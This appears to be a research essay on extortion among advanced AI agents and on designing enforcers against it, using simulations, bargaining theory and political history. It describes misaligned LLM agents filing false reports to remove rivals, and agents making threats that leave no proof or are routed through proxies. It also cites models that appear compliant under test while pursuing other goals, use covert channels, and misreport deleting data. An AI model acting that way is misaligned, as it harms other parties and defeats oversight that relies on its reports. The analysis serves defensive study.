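Half the agents in each environment were good and half were bad. Some bad agents were language models that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. Others had instructions to win aggressively, in some cases with hints or explicit orders to abuse the reporting system. An agent earned nothing more after the system removed it.

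At first, any report was enough to remove an agent. On social media and in the chatbot market, the bad agents trained on unrelated data filed many false reports, although nobody had trained them to abuse the system. Good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing environment, their reports were mostly accurate, probably because removing competitors who overfished left more fish for them. But when agents there were instructed to win aggressively, they accused others so indiscriminately that most agents were gone within three rounds. In rare cases, bad agents also threatened competitors or tried to organise others to file reports.

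False reports became more common as the researchers used more of the misaligned training data, but not clearly more common when there were more competitors.

Ye and Steinhardt then compared four ways of handling reports. Under Checked, a small language model examined the accused agent's recent actions before the system removed it. Backfire also removed any accuser whose report failed this check. RepVote gave each agent a reliability score based on its earlier reports and checked an accusation only when the combined scores of the accusers were high enough. EscRepVote worked in the same way but penalised each further false report more heavily. Its score is

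(2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f)),

where v is the number of valid reports, f the number of false ones, and k sets the severity of the penalty.

Every agent starts with a score of 2/3, just enough for its report to trigger a check. If k is 3, one false report lowers the score to 0.33, a second to 0.17 and a third to 0.10. Under RepVote, the same three reports would lower it only to 0.50, 0.40 and 0.33. An agent could also preserve its influence under RepVote by mixing true reports with false ones. The escalating penalty prevents this, because each false report takes more true ones to offset than the one before.

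The researchers measured how well each method removed bad agents while sparing good ones. A score of 1 means the method did no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better. The first three columns are for bad agents trained on unrelated data, and the last column gives each method's worst result across all twelve combinations of environment and bad agent.

| Method | Social media | Chatbots | Fishing | Worst of 12 |
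|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, and in 8 of them it needed less checking than Checked. Backfire did best in five of the six cases where bad agents had hints or orders to abuse reporting, because those agents filed so many false reports that Backfire removed them quickly. But Backfire also removed good agents for honest mistakes. An enforcer that doesn't know what sort of agents it faces would do better with EscRepVote.

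These results are a good reason to score accusers, but enforcement would be harder against real extortion than it was in the simulations. The checking model could read what the accused had done, whereas an agent making threats would try to leave no record. Ye and Steinhardt also acknowledge that a sophisticated agent might attack the checking model itself. And the scores are of little use if an agent can return under a new name and start again at 2/3. Barron and Guo mention the same weakness at Airbnb, where users could easily open several accounts, and suggest that groups with stable, restricted membership suffer less abuse.

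### Threats that leave little proof

Etsy and TripAdvisor forbid extortion through reviews, but Barron and Guo note that both companies admit in their policies that they can do little about threats made outside their own messaging systems. Powerful agents would have even better ways to keep a threat private. If Alice threatens Bob, she has to convince him that the threat is hers, but she can do this without giving him proof to show a court. Suppose they authenticate messages with a secret key that only the two of them hold. Bob can tell that Alice wrote the message because he knows he didn't, but he can't prove it to anyone else, since he could have forged the message himself.

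Alice might also build the button where Bob can see it, mention what happened to her last target, and wait for an offer without making an explicit demand. To punish this without punishing every ominous act, an enforcer would have to find out whether Alice had any reason to build the button other than the payment she hoped for.

**Proxies.** Alice could create or hire another agent to make the threat, then collect her share through what looks like ordinary trade. Punishing only the proxy wouldn't deter her if she could easily replace it. Punishing whoever benefits would deter her, but it would also let an enemy frame her by threatening Bob for her benefit. A safer rule would require evidence that she benefited and that she directed or created the proxy. Making agents register the successors and copies they create would help show who created a proxy, at least among agents that comply.

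An agent can also make a threat without sending a message, by modifying itself. Suppose Alice rewrites herself so that she will destroy Bob's money unless she receives $1,000. If Bob can read her code, he can see the threat there. If she instead made herself want to destroy his money, an enforcer would need a record of her earlier values and her reasons for the change to tell whether it was a threat. Banning all such changes would be too broad, because it would also stop Bob from committing himself to refuse threats, or from adopting a surrogate goal that gives threateners something harmless to target.

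Inspection could provide excellent proof of a threat if an agent's decisions follow from readable rules. A line of code that carries out the threat when the victim refuses is better evidence than the victim's testimony. But the behaviour of today's language models depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read as a list of intentions, so inspectors rely heavily on tests. *Institutional AI* (2026) reviews evidence that capable models can appear compliant in tests while pursuing other goals elsewhere, and that agents may have covert communication channels. Inspectors must also establish that the code they examined is the code the agent runs.

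An agent's own account is weak evidence too. *Agents of Chaos* describes AI agents that reported deleting confidential information although the underlying data was still accessible. If Alice reported that she had dismantled her button, someone would have to check. Logs are more useful when an outside party keeps them and the agent can't alter them, though they only cover what passes through the logging system.

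Even an accurate inspection can flag mostly innocent agents if few agents are guilty. Suppose 1% of agents have made threats, and an inspection flags 95% of them along with 5% of the innocent. Only about 16% of the flagged agents would be guilty. If an enforcer inspected only agents that other evidence suggested were 50% likely to be guilty, 95% of the flagged agents would be guilty. Inspection is therefore better for testing a credible accusation than for screening everyone.

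Inspecting a target is dangerous for a different reason. Bob's code might prove that he told the truth about Alice, but it would also show how much he would give up to protect what he values. If that leaked, it would help the next threatener more than any reputation would. Bob would be safer if the inspector could reveal only the answer to a narrow question about his accusation.

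## Founding a central authority that does not itself extort

A central authority could collect contributions from every agent, investigate accusations, and help the first target before the threatener moved on to the second, all of which coalitions find difficult. But it would need more power than any threatener, and it could use that power to extort agents itself. Its founders would also have to deal with agents that profit from extortion and don't want it banned.

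### Who would agree to a ban

Baumann expects agents to favour a ban if they don't know whether they will be threateners or targets. They don't have to be very unsure. If Bob gives in 80% of the time, Alice's threat is worth $700 to her on average and costs him $2,800. Suppose an agent has a probability t of ending up in Alice's position, and otherwise ends up in Bob's. Without a ban, its average gain is

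700t − 2,800(1 − t).

This is negative whenever t is below 80%, so even an agent that expects to make most of the threats should want a ban, provided enforcement takes few resources.

If Alice is certain that she will be the threatener, the others must pay her, outvote her or force her. Bob gains from any payment below $2,800, and she loses only $700 by giving up the threat, so he can pay her enough to give it up. But paying her rewards her for having the button. Agents that expect compensation for giving up their means of extortion will acquire such means before negotiations begin. The founders could limit compensation to agents that had them by a certain date, but an agent that foresaw the negotiations would have acquired them in time.

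A majority that outvotes Alice still has to make her comply. It can do so if it can disable her button, but using force against the Y-agents is dangerous because they can destroy the world. Force works best early, while potential threateners are weak, but the founders might then have to act against agents that haven't yet threatened anyone, which is harder to justify.

### What a threat is worth in negotiations

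Alice can also use her button to get better terms for accepting a ban. In 1953, John Nash proposed a way to calculate how much such a threat is worth, which he called bargaining with variable threats. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) describes a simple version for two players who can transfer money to each other. Each player first declares what it will do if negotiations fail. The players then choose the outcome with the largest total payoff and each take half of the gain from agreeing.

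Let s be the largest total, and let a and b be what Alice and Bob would have if negotiations failed. Alice ends up with

a + ½(s − a − b) = ½s + ½(a − b).

Since s is fixed, Alice cares only about a − b, her lead over Bob if negotiations fail. So she is willing to threaten something that would hurt her, as long as it would hurt him more. If δ is the largest lead she can guarantee whatever Bob does, she gets ½s + ½δ and he gets ½s − ½δ.

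Alice and Bob have $20,000 between them. If Alice pressed the button, she would have $9,500 and Bob would have nothing. She therefore gets $10,000 plus half of $9,500, or $14,750, and he gets $5,250. Owning the button earns her $4,750 even though nobody presses it.

The table shows how other threats and penalties would change the result.

| Situation | Alice's lead if negotiations fail | Alice gets | Bob gets |
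|---|---|---|---|
| Alice has no button | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Pressing the button costs her $500 | $9,500 | $14,750 | $5,250 |
| Pressing it costs her $5,000 | $5,000 | $12,500 | $7,500 |
| It costs her $500, and Bob can destroy $2,000 of hers for $1,000 | $8,500 | $14,250 | $5,750 |
| It costs her $500 plus an expected penalty of $3,000 | $6,500 | $13,250 | $6,750 |

Bob gains $500 from having his own weapon even though he never uses it, so both sides have a reason to arm themselves before negotiating. A penalty for carrying out the threat also helps him, but it would have to reach $9,500 to remove Alice's advantage. Founders who can already punish threateners will get better terms from them, which is a good reason to form a coalition before trying to found an authority.

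These payments are much larger than the $700 that Alice's threat was worth when she demanded $1,000 and Bob sometimes refused. Nash's method assumes that Bob is certain she would press the button, and that the two split the gain equally. If Bob could convince her that he would never pay, she would get less. If she could commit to a final demand before he committed to anything, she could take nearly everything he has.

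Under this method, the Y-agents get half of everything, as they demanded in Christiano's example, because if they destroyed the world, both sides would have nothing and neither would have a lead. A ban on extortion negotiated this way would give them 49 points in exchange for promising not to extort anyone again.

### Terms that depend less on threats

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor objects that this way of dividing gains encourages everyone to invent worse ways to hurt each other. If an agent discovers how to do something, at no cost to itself, that its opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid, the agent can expect $500 for not doing it.

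Diffractor traces the problem to an assumption, used in some derivations of the method, that having more options never makes a player worse off. This assumption fails in the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A sensible opponent swerves for a car that has never had a steering wheel, but if someone installs one, the opponent can insist that the drivers take turns swerving. Similarly, Bob might pay to avoid a disaster that Alice could not prevent, but refuse if she could simply leave the button alone.

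Diffractor instead proposes changing what happens if negotiations fail. Each agent would do what is best for itself given what the other is doing, rather than choosing whatever gives it the most leverage. More precisely, the fallback would be a correlated equilibrium, which is a joint plan, possibly based on a shared random signal, that no agent can gain by abandoning alone. The agents would then split any gain over this fallback equally.

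This protects Bob from the original threat. Once negotiations have failed, pressing the button would only lose Alice $500, so she would not press it and each would keep $10,000. It does not protect him if she would benefit from pressing it. Suppose ruining him would give her a reputation worth $800. The fallback would then leave her with $10,300 and him with nothing. After they split the remaining $9,700 equally, she would have $15,150, just as under Nash's method.

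Diffractor presents this as a possible way forward but leaves two problems unsolved. There are usually many correlated equilibria, some much better for one side than the other, and no principled way to choose between them. With more than two agents, it is also unclear what a group should expect if it breaks away, because that depends on whether everyone else unites against it or splits up too.

One commenter on the essay pointed out that agents would have an incentive to change their preferences before negotiating. If Alice made herself enjoy pressing the button, the fallback would have to include her pressing it. The commenter also defended taking threats seriously even when carrying them out would harm the agent making them, since an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance may rationally commit to doing so. Another suggestion was to base the fallback on what happens when negotiations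 fail. That would reward only threats that agents carry out, but if most negotiations succeeded, there would be few failures to learn from.

The founders would also have to agree on a bargaining method before using it. Alice prefers Nash's, which gives her $4,750 more than Diffractor's. She would accept Diffractor's only if the others refused to negotiate on any other terms, and that requires the same firmness as refusing her threat.

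### What a protector can charge

Suppose Bob finds a protector, Carol, who also has $10,000 and can disable Alice's button for free. She could ask Bob to pay her to help or Alice to pay her not to intervene.

Kohlberg and Neyman's *value*, which builds on work by Nash, Lloyd Shapley and John Harsanyi, estimates what each position is worth when there are more than two agents. For every way of splitting the agents into two opposing groups, it calculates the largest lead each group could guarantee over the other. It then averages the leads of the groups that include a given agent, first among groups of the same size and then across all sizes. Kohlberg and Neyman show that only this method satisfies five conditions. Two of them are that the agents must share the largest available total, and that an agent that can't affect anyone's payoff and never earns anything must get nothing.

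With three agents, the button matters only when Alice and Carol oppose Bob, because Carol disables it if she sides with him. The button adds $9,500 to Alice and Carol's lead over Bob. Bob loses a third of that, or $3,167, and Alice and Carol gain $1,583 each. The table extends the calculation to more protectors, each starting with $10,000.

| Who can disable the button | Alice | Bob | Each protector |
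|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $14,750 | $5,250 | – |
| Carol alone | $11,583 | $6,833 | $11,583 |
| Two protectors, but only together | $12,375 | $6,042 | $10,792 |
| Either of two protectors | $10,792 | $7,625 | $10,792 |
| Any of eight protectors | $10,106 | $9,050 | $10,106 |

Bob is better off with Carol's help than without it, but she profits from the danger as much as Alice does. Adding a second protector whose consent is also necessary makes Bob worse off than having Carol alone, because Alice then has to win over only one of the two. Bob does best when many agents can each protect him without anyone's permission.

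An earlier version of the work, Kohlberg and Neyman's working paper *Cooperative Strategic Games* (2017), finds a similar pattern for officials who can withhold approval. If a large population can produce nothing without a regulator's consent, the regulator's position is worth 25% of total output. If two regulators must both agree, their positions are together worth 42%. If approval from either one is enough, the figure is about 8%. These figures measure the temptation to demand bribes and don't predict how much officials will collect.

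Punishment reduces that temptation. If an official who wrongly withholds approval can expect a penalty worth a fraction c of the lost output, the value of the position is multiplied by (1 − c)². A penalty worth half the lost output would reduce a single regulator's 25% to about 6%. But this requires someone who can impose the penalty on the authority.

### States as protection rackets

Tilly (1985) argues in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* that European states developed in much this way. He defines a racketeer as someone who creates a threat and then charges for reducing it. In his view, governments often fit this definition because they exaggerate or provoke foreign threats and because their own demands may be the greatest danger their subjects face. The rulers who built these states were mostly trying to defeat rivals. They needed taxes and credit to pay for wars, and to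 collect taxes they had to disarm the local lords who could resist them.

Tilly uses the historian Frederic Lane's calculation of what such a ruler earns. If protection costs a prince 50 million pounds and he collects 75 million in taxes, the remaining 25 million is tribute. Lane expected tribute to depend on who controls the government. Citizens in control would try to keep both costs and tribute low. A king would maximise tribute, while managers who owned the government would also raise their own wages, making protection look more expensive than it was. An enforcer that keeps its own accounts could hide extortion in the same way.

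Tilly doesn't think force explains everything governments do, and he admits his essay offers few illustrations and no real evidence. He also argues that popular resistance forced rulers to provide protection and accept limits on their power. Resistance worked because rulers needed their subjects' money and cooperation, but a future enforcer with its own machines and resources might not need them.

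*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) gives the best-known reason for preferring one extortionist to many. It compares roving bandits, who steal whatever they can find, with a stationary bandit, who settles down and steals through taxation. Roving bandits leave people little reason to produce anything. A secure stationary bandit takes a share of everything his subjects produce, so he gains by leaving them enough to invest and by protecting them from other thieves.

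A ruler's restraint depends on how long he expects to rule. Suppose a farm is worth $100 and brings him $10 a year in tax. Taxing it earns him more than seizing it only if he rules for more than ten years, so if he fears a coup next year, he gains more by seizing it now. Because dictators can seldom guarantee an orderly succession, Olson's *Dictadura, democracia y desarrollo* (1994) predicts that few dictatorships will perform well economically for more than a generation. An enforcer that never dies might plan further ahead, but only if it expects to stay in power.

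Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that real stationary bandits such as Stalin and Mao did not behave like businesses maximising profit. The objection is more serious for agents with unfamiliar values. A ruler that wants a large tax base has a reason to protect Bob's farm, but that gives it no reason to care about the animals Bob values. It might threaten to harm them if that made him pay more, while still protecting his property.

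*The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 2006) compares one extortionist with several in a model of peasants and bandits. In the simplest case, a peasant who spends a share x of his time defending his crop keeps a share x of what he grows in the remaining time. He keeps the most by spending half his time on defence, which leaves him half of half a crop, or 0.25. Half the population become bandits, and output averages 0.25 per person.

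A single ruler can protect peasants more efficiently than they can protect themselves. If he takes crops no more easily than bandits do, total output usually rises, but each peasant still ends up with 0.25 and the ruler keeps the rest of the gain. If he takes them more easily, peasants can become worse off than under anarchy. In one example, they spend two thirds of their time guarding their crops from him and keep only 0.148, even though there are no bandits left. Total output can also fall if his elite guard is large enough.

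Competing rulers do no better for the peasants. They compete by hiring warriors to seize one another's territory rather than by offering lower taxes. New rulers keep entering until fighting uses up almost all the gains from protection, and output falls nearly to its level under anarchy. A monopolist avoids this waste, but in the model peasants are better off under a monopolist than under anarchy only if he is worse than bandits at taking their crops. Konrad and Skaperdas think he is more likely to be better at it, since he is better organised.

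Security of tenure may not always make rivals more peaceful either. Skaperdas, in *Restraining the Genuine Homo Economicus*, finds that a longer shadow of the future can intensify conflict, presumably because whoever wins now will be in a stronger position later. Agents might therefore fight especially hard over a permanent monopoly on enforcement.

### Subjects who resist together

In a 1997 article, the political scientist Barry Weingast modelled how citizens can restrain a ruler who depends on their support. No single group can remove him, but he loses power if enough of them resist together. He can therefore abuse one group and keep another loyal by sharing the proceeds with it.

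Suppose the authority takes $300 from Bob and offers Carol $100 of it to stay out of the dispute. Resisting costs each of them $50 and succeeds only if both do it. Carol would be $150 worse off for helping him, so she helps only if she expects later abuses by the authority to cost her more than that. She also needs to believe that Bob would help her in turn.

In Weingast's account, a constitution helps by setting limits that everyone recognises, so citizens know when to resist and can expect others to do the same. For an authority that punishes extortion, a limit such as "no confiscation without a published judgment" would be more useful than "no unjust confiscation", because agents with different values would disagree about what is unjust. Even a clear limit will not restrain an authority that can defeat all its subjects at once, so they must keep enough combined power to overthrow it.

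One way to preserve that power is to never give the authority an army. Gillian Hadfield and Weingast argued in 2012 that a legal order needs a common institution to decide what counts as wrongdoing but can leave punishment to ordinary people. In their model, buyers boycott a seller who has broken the rules, and the boycott works only if enough buyers join. They will keep joining only if the rules are public, clear and stable, and usually protect what they care about.

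This gives the authority a reason to judge fairly, since the other agents may ignore its judgments if it sells them. But it might still get away with extorting an unpopular agent, because few others would examine the case closely. The arrangement also leaves the free-rider problem unsolved.

### Dividing the authority's powers

Dividing a central authority's powers could make abuse harder without requiring everyone to resist at once. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* takes the US Constitution as a model for living with powerful AI. The framers gave each official no more power than the job required, and set institutions against each other so that none could easily become a tyrant. Foresight Institute accepts that this makes government slower, but considers the delay worthwhile to avoid the worst outcomes.

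Kohlberg and Neyman's results suggest that it matters how the powers are divided. If Bob needs the consent of several bodies before anyone protects him, each can charge for it, so any one of them should be able to shelter him or disable Alice's button. Confiscating Alice's property should instead require several bodies to agree, so that no single one can extort her by threatening a false conviction. However, if she is guilty, she may escape by bribing only one of them.

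The two rules could be combined by letting any single body order a temporary measure, such as disabling a weapon for a month, while requiring broad agreement for permanent penalties. A corrupt body could still threaten to disable harmless equipment, so the others would need the power to reverse its decisions and punish it. A body should not keep the fines it imposes, which could go to a fund for victims instead.

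### An enforcer with no use for tribute

A ruler extorts because it wants what its subjects have. If agents could design an enforcer that wanted only to apply their agreement, they would remove that motive. In their 2022 report on advanced AI and lock-in, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that this could become technically feasible. Digital systems can store exact copies of their goals and correct errors in them, so an institution run by AI could pursue the same aims for millions of years or longer. The institution would also need enough power to defend itself, which the report suggests it could get if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up.

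Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how such an institution might stay faithful to its constitution. Its founders would train an advanced AI to understand the constitution and make enforcing it the AI's goal. They would give the AI the means to do so and store copies of the AI in several places. If later versions learned and changed, an original copy could check whether they still had the same goal. Forethought compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means and treating their answer as final.

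Alice and Bob could each inspect such an enforcer before giving it any power. They would have to trust its commitment to the terms they had agreed on, but not each other's values. This is more promising than hoping that a conqueror will tax moderately, but it depends on learning how to make an AI pursue exactly the goal its designers intended. Bob must also be able to verify that Alice has not given the enforcer a hidden loyalty to her, and inspectors can't yet do this reliably.

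Checking against the original copy would detect drift but not a mistake that was there from the start. The enforcer would also have to apply old wording to threats its founders never imagined and might have disagreed about. Finally, an enforcer that cares about preventing executed threats can itself be a target of extortion. Alice could offer to carry out fewer threats if it let her keep some of her profits. Its designers would have to decide in advance whether it should ever accept such an offer.

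### Managing without a monopoly

Some proposals avoid creating a single enforcer. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a system of deterrence in which rival states would sabotage any AI project that threatened to make one of them dominant. No state would have to trust an authority it couldn't stop. But each state would have to judge correctly what its rivals were doing, and might attack a harmless project by mistake. The system is also better suited to preventing dominance than to protecting one weak agent from extortion, which the powerful states might not care about.

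A mixed arrangement would create a common authority and let its members switch it off. Suppose it runs on computers that any 30% of the members can disable. A smaller group couldn't misuse the switch, and the authority couldn't survive by keeping the loyalty of a bare majority. But any bloc that large could demand concessions by threatening to shut down enforcement for everyone. Raising the threshold would make such extortion harder, but it would also make it harder for minorities to stop an abusive authority.

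Foresight Institute argues for relying on voluntary cooperation. If every agent is only a small part of the world, each has an interest in preserving a system that lets it trade with the rest, and the others can restrain any agent that turns to force. They don't need to agree on what is good or design a perfect ruler. The institute also warns that trying to create a single dominant AI could start a war before the attempt succeeded. If others believed that someone was about to take over the world, they would have a reason to attack first, even if they were wrong, and founding a central enforcer could provoke the same fear.

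This approach has two weaknesses as a defence against extortion. Foresight Institute acknowledges that it may fail if one agent grows nearly as large as the rest of the world combined. It also relies on a boundary between voluntary and involuntary dealings, which Alice wouldn't cross by making animals suffer on her own land.

Konrad and Skaperdas are more pessimistic about small communities. In their model, people are best off when they govern themselves, but free riding keeps such groups small, and small groups have to spend too much on defence to survive among larger predators. This problem may not arise if defence is much easier than attack. Forethought suggests this could be true of settlements around different stars, in which case many small powers might survive indefinitely. But distance would not protect them from value-destroying threats.

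### Locking in the wrong rule

The more durable an authority is, the more its founders' mistakes matter. In the past, rulers died, new generations had different values, and new technology disrupted old institutions. Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove all three sources of change. Digital minds needn't die, people could choose their successors' values, and eventually there might be no major technologies left to invent.

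If the founders define extortion using the wrong baseline, the enforcer might forbid ordinary hard bargaining forever, or allow agents to profit from cruelty as long as they truly enjoyed it. The founders might also overlook kinds of minds that do not exist yet, so that nobody punished threats against those minds. Minority values are at particular risk. A majority that wrote the rules could classify a minority's way of life as a threat, and the enforcer would then prevent the minority from resisting or moving away.

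Allowing amendments would help correct such errors, but it would also let extortionists try to repeal the ban. If they had a 1% chance of succeeding each century, the ban would have only a 37% chance of surviving for 10,000 years. Requiring unanimity for any change would make repeal much harder, but anyone who benefited from a mistake could then block its correction or demand payment for agreeing to it.

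A sensible compromise would be to limit the authority's task and term at first. It might punish only explicit threats of severe harm, and need renewed consent after a fixed period. Its founders could make a few protections hard to remove, such as the right to a hearing and a ban on punishing agents for their values alone, but leave the definition of extortion easier to revise. Some threateners would wait for the term to end, and the authority might have to negotiate with them at each renewal. That seems a smaller danger than giving permanent power to an untested rule, unless the founders have good reason to think they will never again be strong enough to impose one.

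## Testing whether enforcement removes the selection pressure on values

Even if an authority made extortion so rare that agents lost little to it in total, extortion would still affect which values control the future if one group of agents kept losing more than the rest. If every agent lost 2% of its resources to extortion each year, the waste would be enormous, but no values would gain influence relative to others. If only the agents that cared about animals lost anything, a much smaller loss would eventually reduce their share of the world's resources to almost nothing.

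### A growth model

Suppose an agent's resources grow each period at the rate

g = r − x − c + y,

where r is the ordinary return on its resources, x is what it loses to extortion, c is what it spends on enforcement, and y is what it gains by threatening others, all as shares of what it owns. If holders of value A grow at rate g(A) and holders of value B at rate g(B), then after t periods the ratio of A's resources to B's is its starting value multiplied by

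e^([g(A) − g(B)] × t).

If both groups earn the same ordinary return, r cancels out and only the other differences between them affect the ratio of A to B. When A grows more slowly than B, this ratio halves every 0.693 / [g(B) − g(A)] periods.

| Situation | A's disadvantage per period | The ratio halves in |
|---|---|---|
| A loses 0.5% to extortion and B loses nothing | 0.5% | 139 periods |
| The same, and B gains 0.5% by making threats | 1% | 69 periods |
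| Enforcement stops 90% of A's loss, at no cost to A | 0.05% | 1,386 periods |
| The same, but A alone pays 0.05% for enforcement | 0.1% | 693 periods |
| The same, but A alone pays 0.45% for enforcement | 0.5% | 139 periods |
| A and B both lose 2% | 0 | Never |

Enforcement that stops 90% of the loss makes A's decline ten times slower but doesn't end it. If A and B start out equal, A falls to about a thousandth of the total after about 1,386 periods without enforcement and 13,863 with it. The model is crude because it keeps the rates constant, even though threateners would have less to take from A as it shrank.

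Enforcement can create a disadvantage where there was none. Suppose every agent loses 0.5% a period to extortion, so no value is at a disadvantage. A ban then stops 90% of extortion, and threateners direct the rest at the tenth of agents that are easiest to extort. If all agents are the same size, those agents still lose 0.5% a period while the others lose nothing, so their size relative to the others halves every 139 periods. This danger is realistic because *Factors of extortion scenarios* predicts that extortionists will look for whichever agent they judge most vulnerable.

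An enforcer that wants to preserve the balance of values should therefore first protect the agents that lose the largest share of their resources, even if protecting others would prevent more extortion in total. This is another reason for a general norm that covers rare values.

### When a small disadvantage matters

A group's resources can grow while its share of the total shrinks. If the ordinary return is 3% and A's disadvantage is 0.05%, A's resources grow by 2.95% a period forever, but its share approaches zero. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, distinguishes this from extinction but considers both disastrous. He is concerned with agents that still value play, art and conscious experience for their own sake and compete with others who have given these up to become more efficient. Even if the first kind stayed as numerous as before, their competitors would use most of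 the universe for things of little worth.

A falling share is bad for A if A cares how everyone's resources are used, but not if it only wants a pleasant territory of fixed size. A smaller share also leaves A with less money for enforcement and perhaps fewer votes on the rules, so A's disadvantage may grow.

A small disadvantage has little effect if it ends soon enough. Suppose agents finish dividing up everything they can reach after 200 periods, and nobody can take anything from anyone else afterwards. A disadvantage of 0.05% would then reduce the ratio of A to B by less than 10%, while one of 0.5% would reduce it by 63%. The expansion of the universe may eventually create a similar situation. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, notes that it will cut groups of galaxies off from one another, but this will take tens of billions of years, which leaves a great deal of time for selection.

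The end of growth is not enough by itself to end selection, because an agent that earns nothing and loses 0.05% a period still shrinks. Assadi also gives a reason to expect stronger selection in a stagnant world. When technology changes quickly, an advantageous practice may become useless before it has spread everywhere, but if progress stops, it can keep spreading until it has replaced every alternative.

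Small losses matter most when agents have almost nothing to spare. *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* describes the worry that AIs which copy themselves very quickly will compete until they can barely support themselves, and will lose any values that don't help them do so. In such a world, an agent that earned 0.04% more than it needed to survive would not survive losing 0.05%.

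But persuasion can stop the decline. Suppose 0.01% of B's resources pass to A in each period because their owners change their minds. A's share of the total then settles at 0.01% divided by A's disadvantage, which is 2% if the disadvantage is 0.5% and 20% if it is 0.05%. With enough recruits, partial enforcement can permanently raise A's share instead of only delaying its disappearance.

How long this takes depends on the length of a period. If a period is a year, the ratio takes 1,386 years to halve, which is longer than most states have lasted. But Bostrom points out that minds running as software could double in number within days, so the process may be quite fast. If a period is a day, the ratio halves in under four years.

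An enforcer would have trouble measuring such a small disadvantage. Suppose luck typically moves an agent's growth rate up or down by five percentage points each period. To be reasonably confident of detecting a gap of 0.05 points, the enforcer would need to follow about 800 holders of each value for 100 periods, even if nothing else affecting growth differed between the two groups. Counting threats is much easier, but it doesn't show whether enforcement has removed the selection pressure on values.

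### Values that disappear before anyone threatens them

Counting threats can be badly misleading, because extortion also becomes rare when the agents worth extorting are gone. Bostrom observes that agents that expect to lose a competition may give up the activities that put them at a disadvantage before anyone overtakes them. Similarly, an agent could stop caring about animals because it expected others to threaten the animals. If fear led 0.1% of A's holders to switch to B in every period, the ratio of A to B would halve in fewer than 693 periods, even if nobody ever made a threat.

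Hiding a value is less drastic than abandoning it, but it also has drawbacks. An agent that conceals its concern for animals can't offer to pay its neighbours to treat animals better, and can't easily ask an enforcer to protect it from threats to harm them. A surrogate goal might let the agent hold the value openly, if threateners were willing to target the surrogate instead.

A ban can prevent this only if agents expect the ban to last. An agent that thinks enforcement will collapse in fifty years might change its values now, or design successors that don't share them. The enforcer should therefore track which values agents abandon and why, as well as how fast the agents that still hold those values grow.

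### Bargaining advantages that stay legal

No workable ban on extortion would forbid an agent to wait for a better offer, but patience helps an agent get a better deal. Suppose Alice and Bob can gain $100 by agreeing, and each round of delay reduces the value of the deal by 1% for Alice and 3% for Bob. In the standard model, where they take turns making offers, Alice gets about $75.

If agents make such deals all the time, the effect compounds. Suppose an equal split would give each agent a gain worth 1% of its resources per period. A three-to-one split then gives the patient side 1.5% and the impatient side 0.5%, and the ratio of impatient to patient agents halves in about 69 periods, twice as fast as under the extortion in the table's first row. The values that lose out may well be the same as under extortion. An agent that wants to end current suffering loses something with every delay,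 while one that plans to build monuments in a distant galaxy can wait.

Willingness to walk away works the same way. If Alice doesn't much care whether a deal happens, she can demand $80 of the $100, and if Bob has no other partner, he will do better to accept $20 than to get nothing. Bob could pretend to be just as indifferent, but not convincingly if everyone knows how badly he needs the deal, so the strategy-stealing assumption fails here too.

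Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, lists other advantages that need not involve extortion. Agents that act without checking whether they are making a mistake may get ahead of those that reflect. Agents that don't care what their successors value don't have to use resources to control them. Agents that want to protect frail biological humans are vulnerable in a way that others aren't. Selection might also favour agents that come to want power or resources for their own sake.

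Stretching the definition of extortion to cover all of this would be a mistake, because almost any successful bargain would then be suspect. Giving Bob more trading partners would remove most of Alice's leverage without forbidding anything. Bostrom also suggests taxing agents that sacrifice everything to efficiency and subsidising those with the values worth preserving. A subsidy could also offset Bob's losses from bargaining, but it would give agents a reason to feign weak bargaining positions. The enforcer would also have to decide which values deserved support, a decision that a neutral ban avoids.

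### Extortion by reward

*Non-coercive extortion in game theory* (Ramírez, Nagel et al., 2025) describes a scheme that a badly drafted ban could miss. The extortionist demands a fee from the target and commits that, if the target refuses, he will reward someone else for doing something that hurts the target.

For example, Carol earns $50 by keeping bees and could earn $40 by keeping sheep. Her bees pollinate Bob's orchard, which earns him $100 with them and $30 without. Left alone, Carol keeps bees. Alice now tells Bob that unless he pays her $60, she will give Carol $11 to switch to sheep:

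| What happens | Alice gains | Bob ends with | Carol ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Bob pays | $60 | $40 | $50 |
| Bob refuses and Alice pays Carol | −$11 | $30 | $51 |

The reward must be more than the $10 Carol would give up by switching, and the fee must be less than the $70 Bob would lose. Ramírez and colleagues also require each version of the game to have a single stable outcome (a unique pure Nash equilibrium), so that Bob can predict what Carol will do. Alice must bind herself as well, because once Bob has refused, she would rather keep her $11. The researchers note that smart contracts, programs that make payments automatically when certain conditions hold, could provide the commitment.

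They call the scheme non-coercive because Alice promises a reward instead of a punishment. It is still extortion under the neutral rule adapted from Nozick, because paying Carol would leave Bob worse off than if Alice had no dealings with him, and Alice would not pay her without the prospect of a fee. But a ban that listed forbidden acts would probably miss the scheme, because nobody steals, lies or breaks anything. The scheme is also hard to detect, because Carol does slightly better if Bob refuses and so has little reason to report Alice, and a payment to a beekeeper looks like ordinary business.

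The agents most exposed to extortion are those that depend on or care about what others do. If Bob cares how animals live on other people's land, Alice can threaten to pay any landowner to treat the animals there worse. She has no such threat to make against an agent that cares only about its own territory and doesn't rely on its neighbours.

### Selection that enforcement creates

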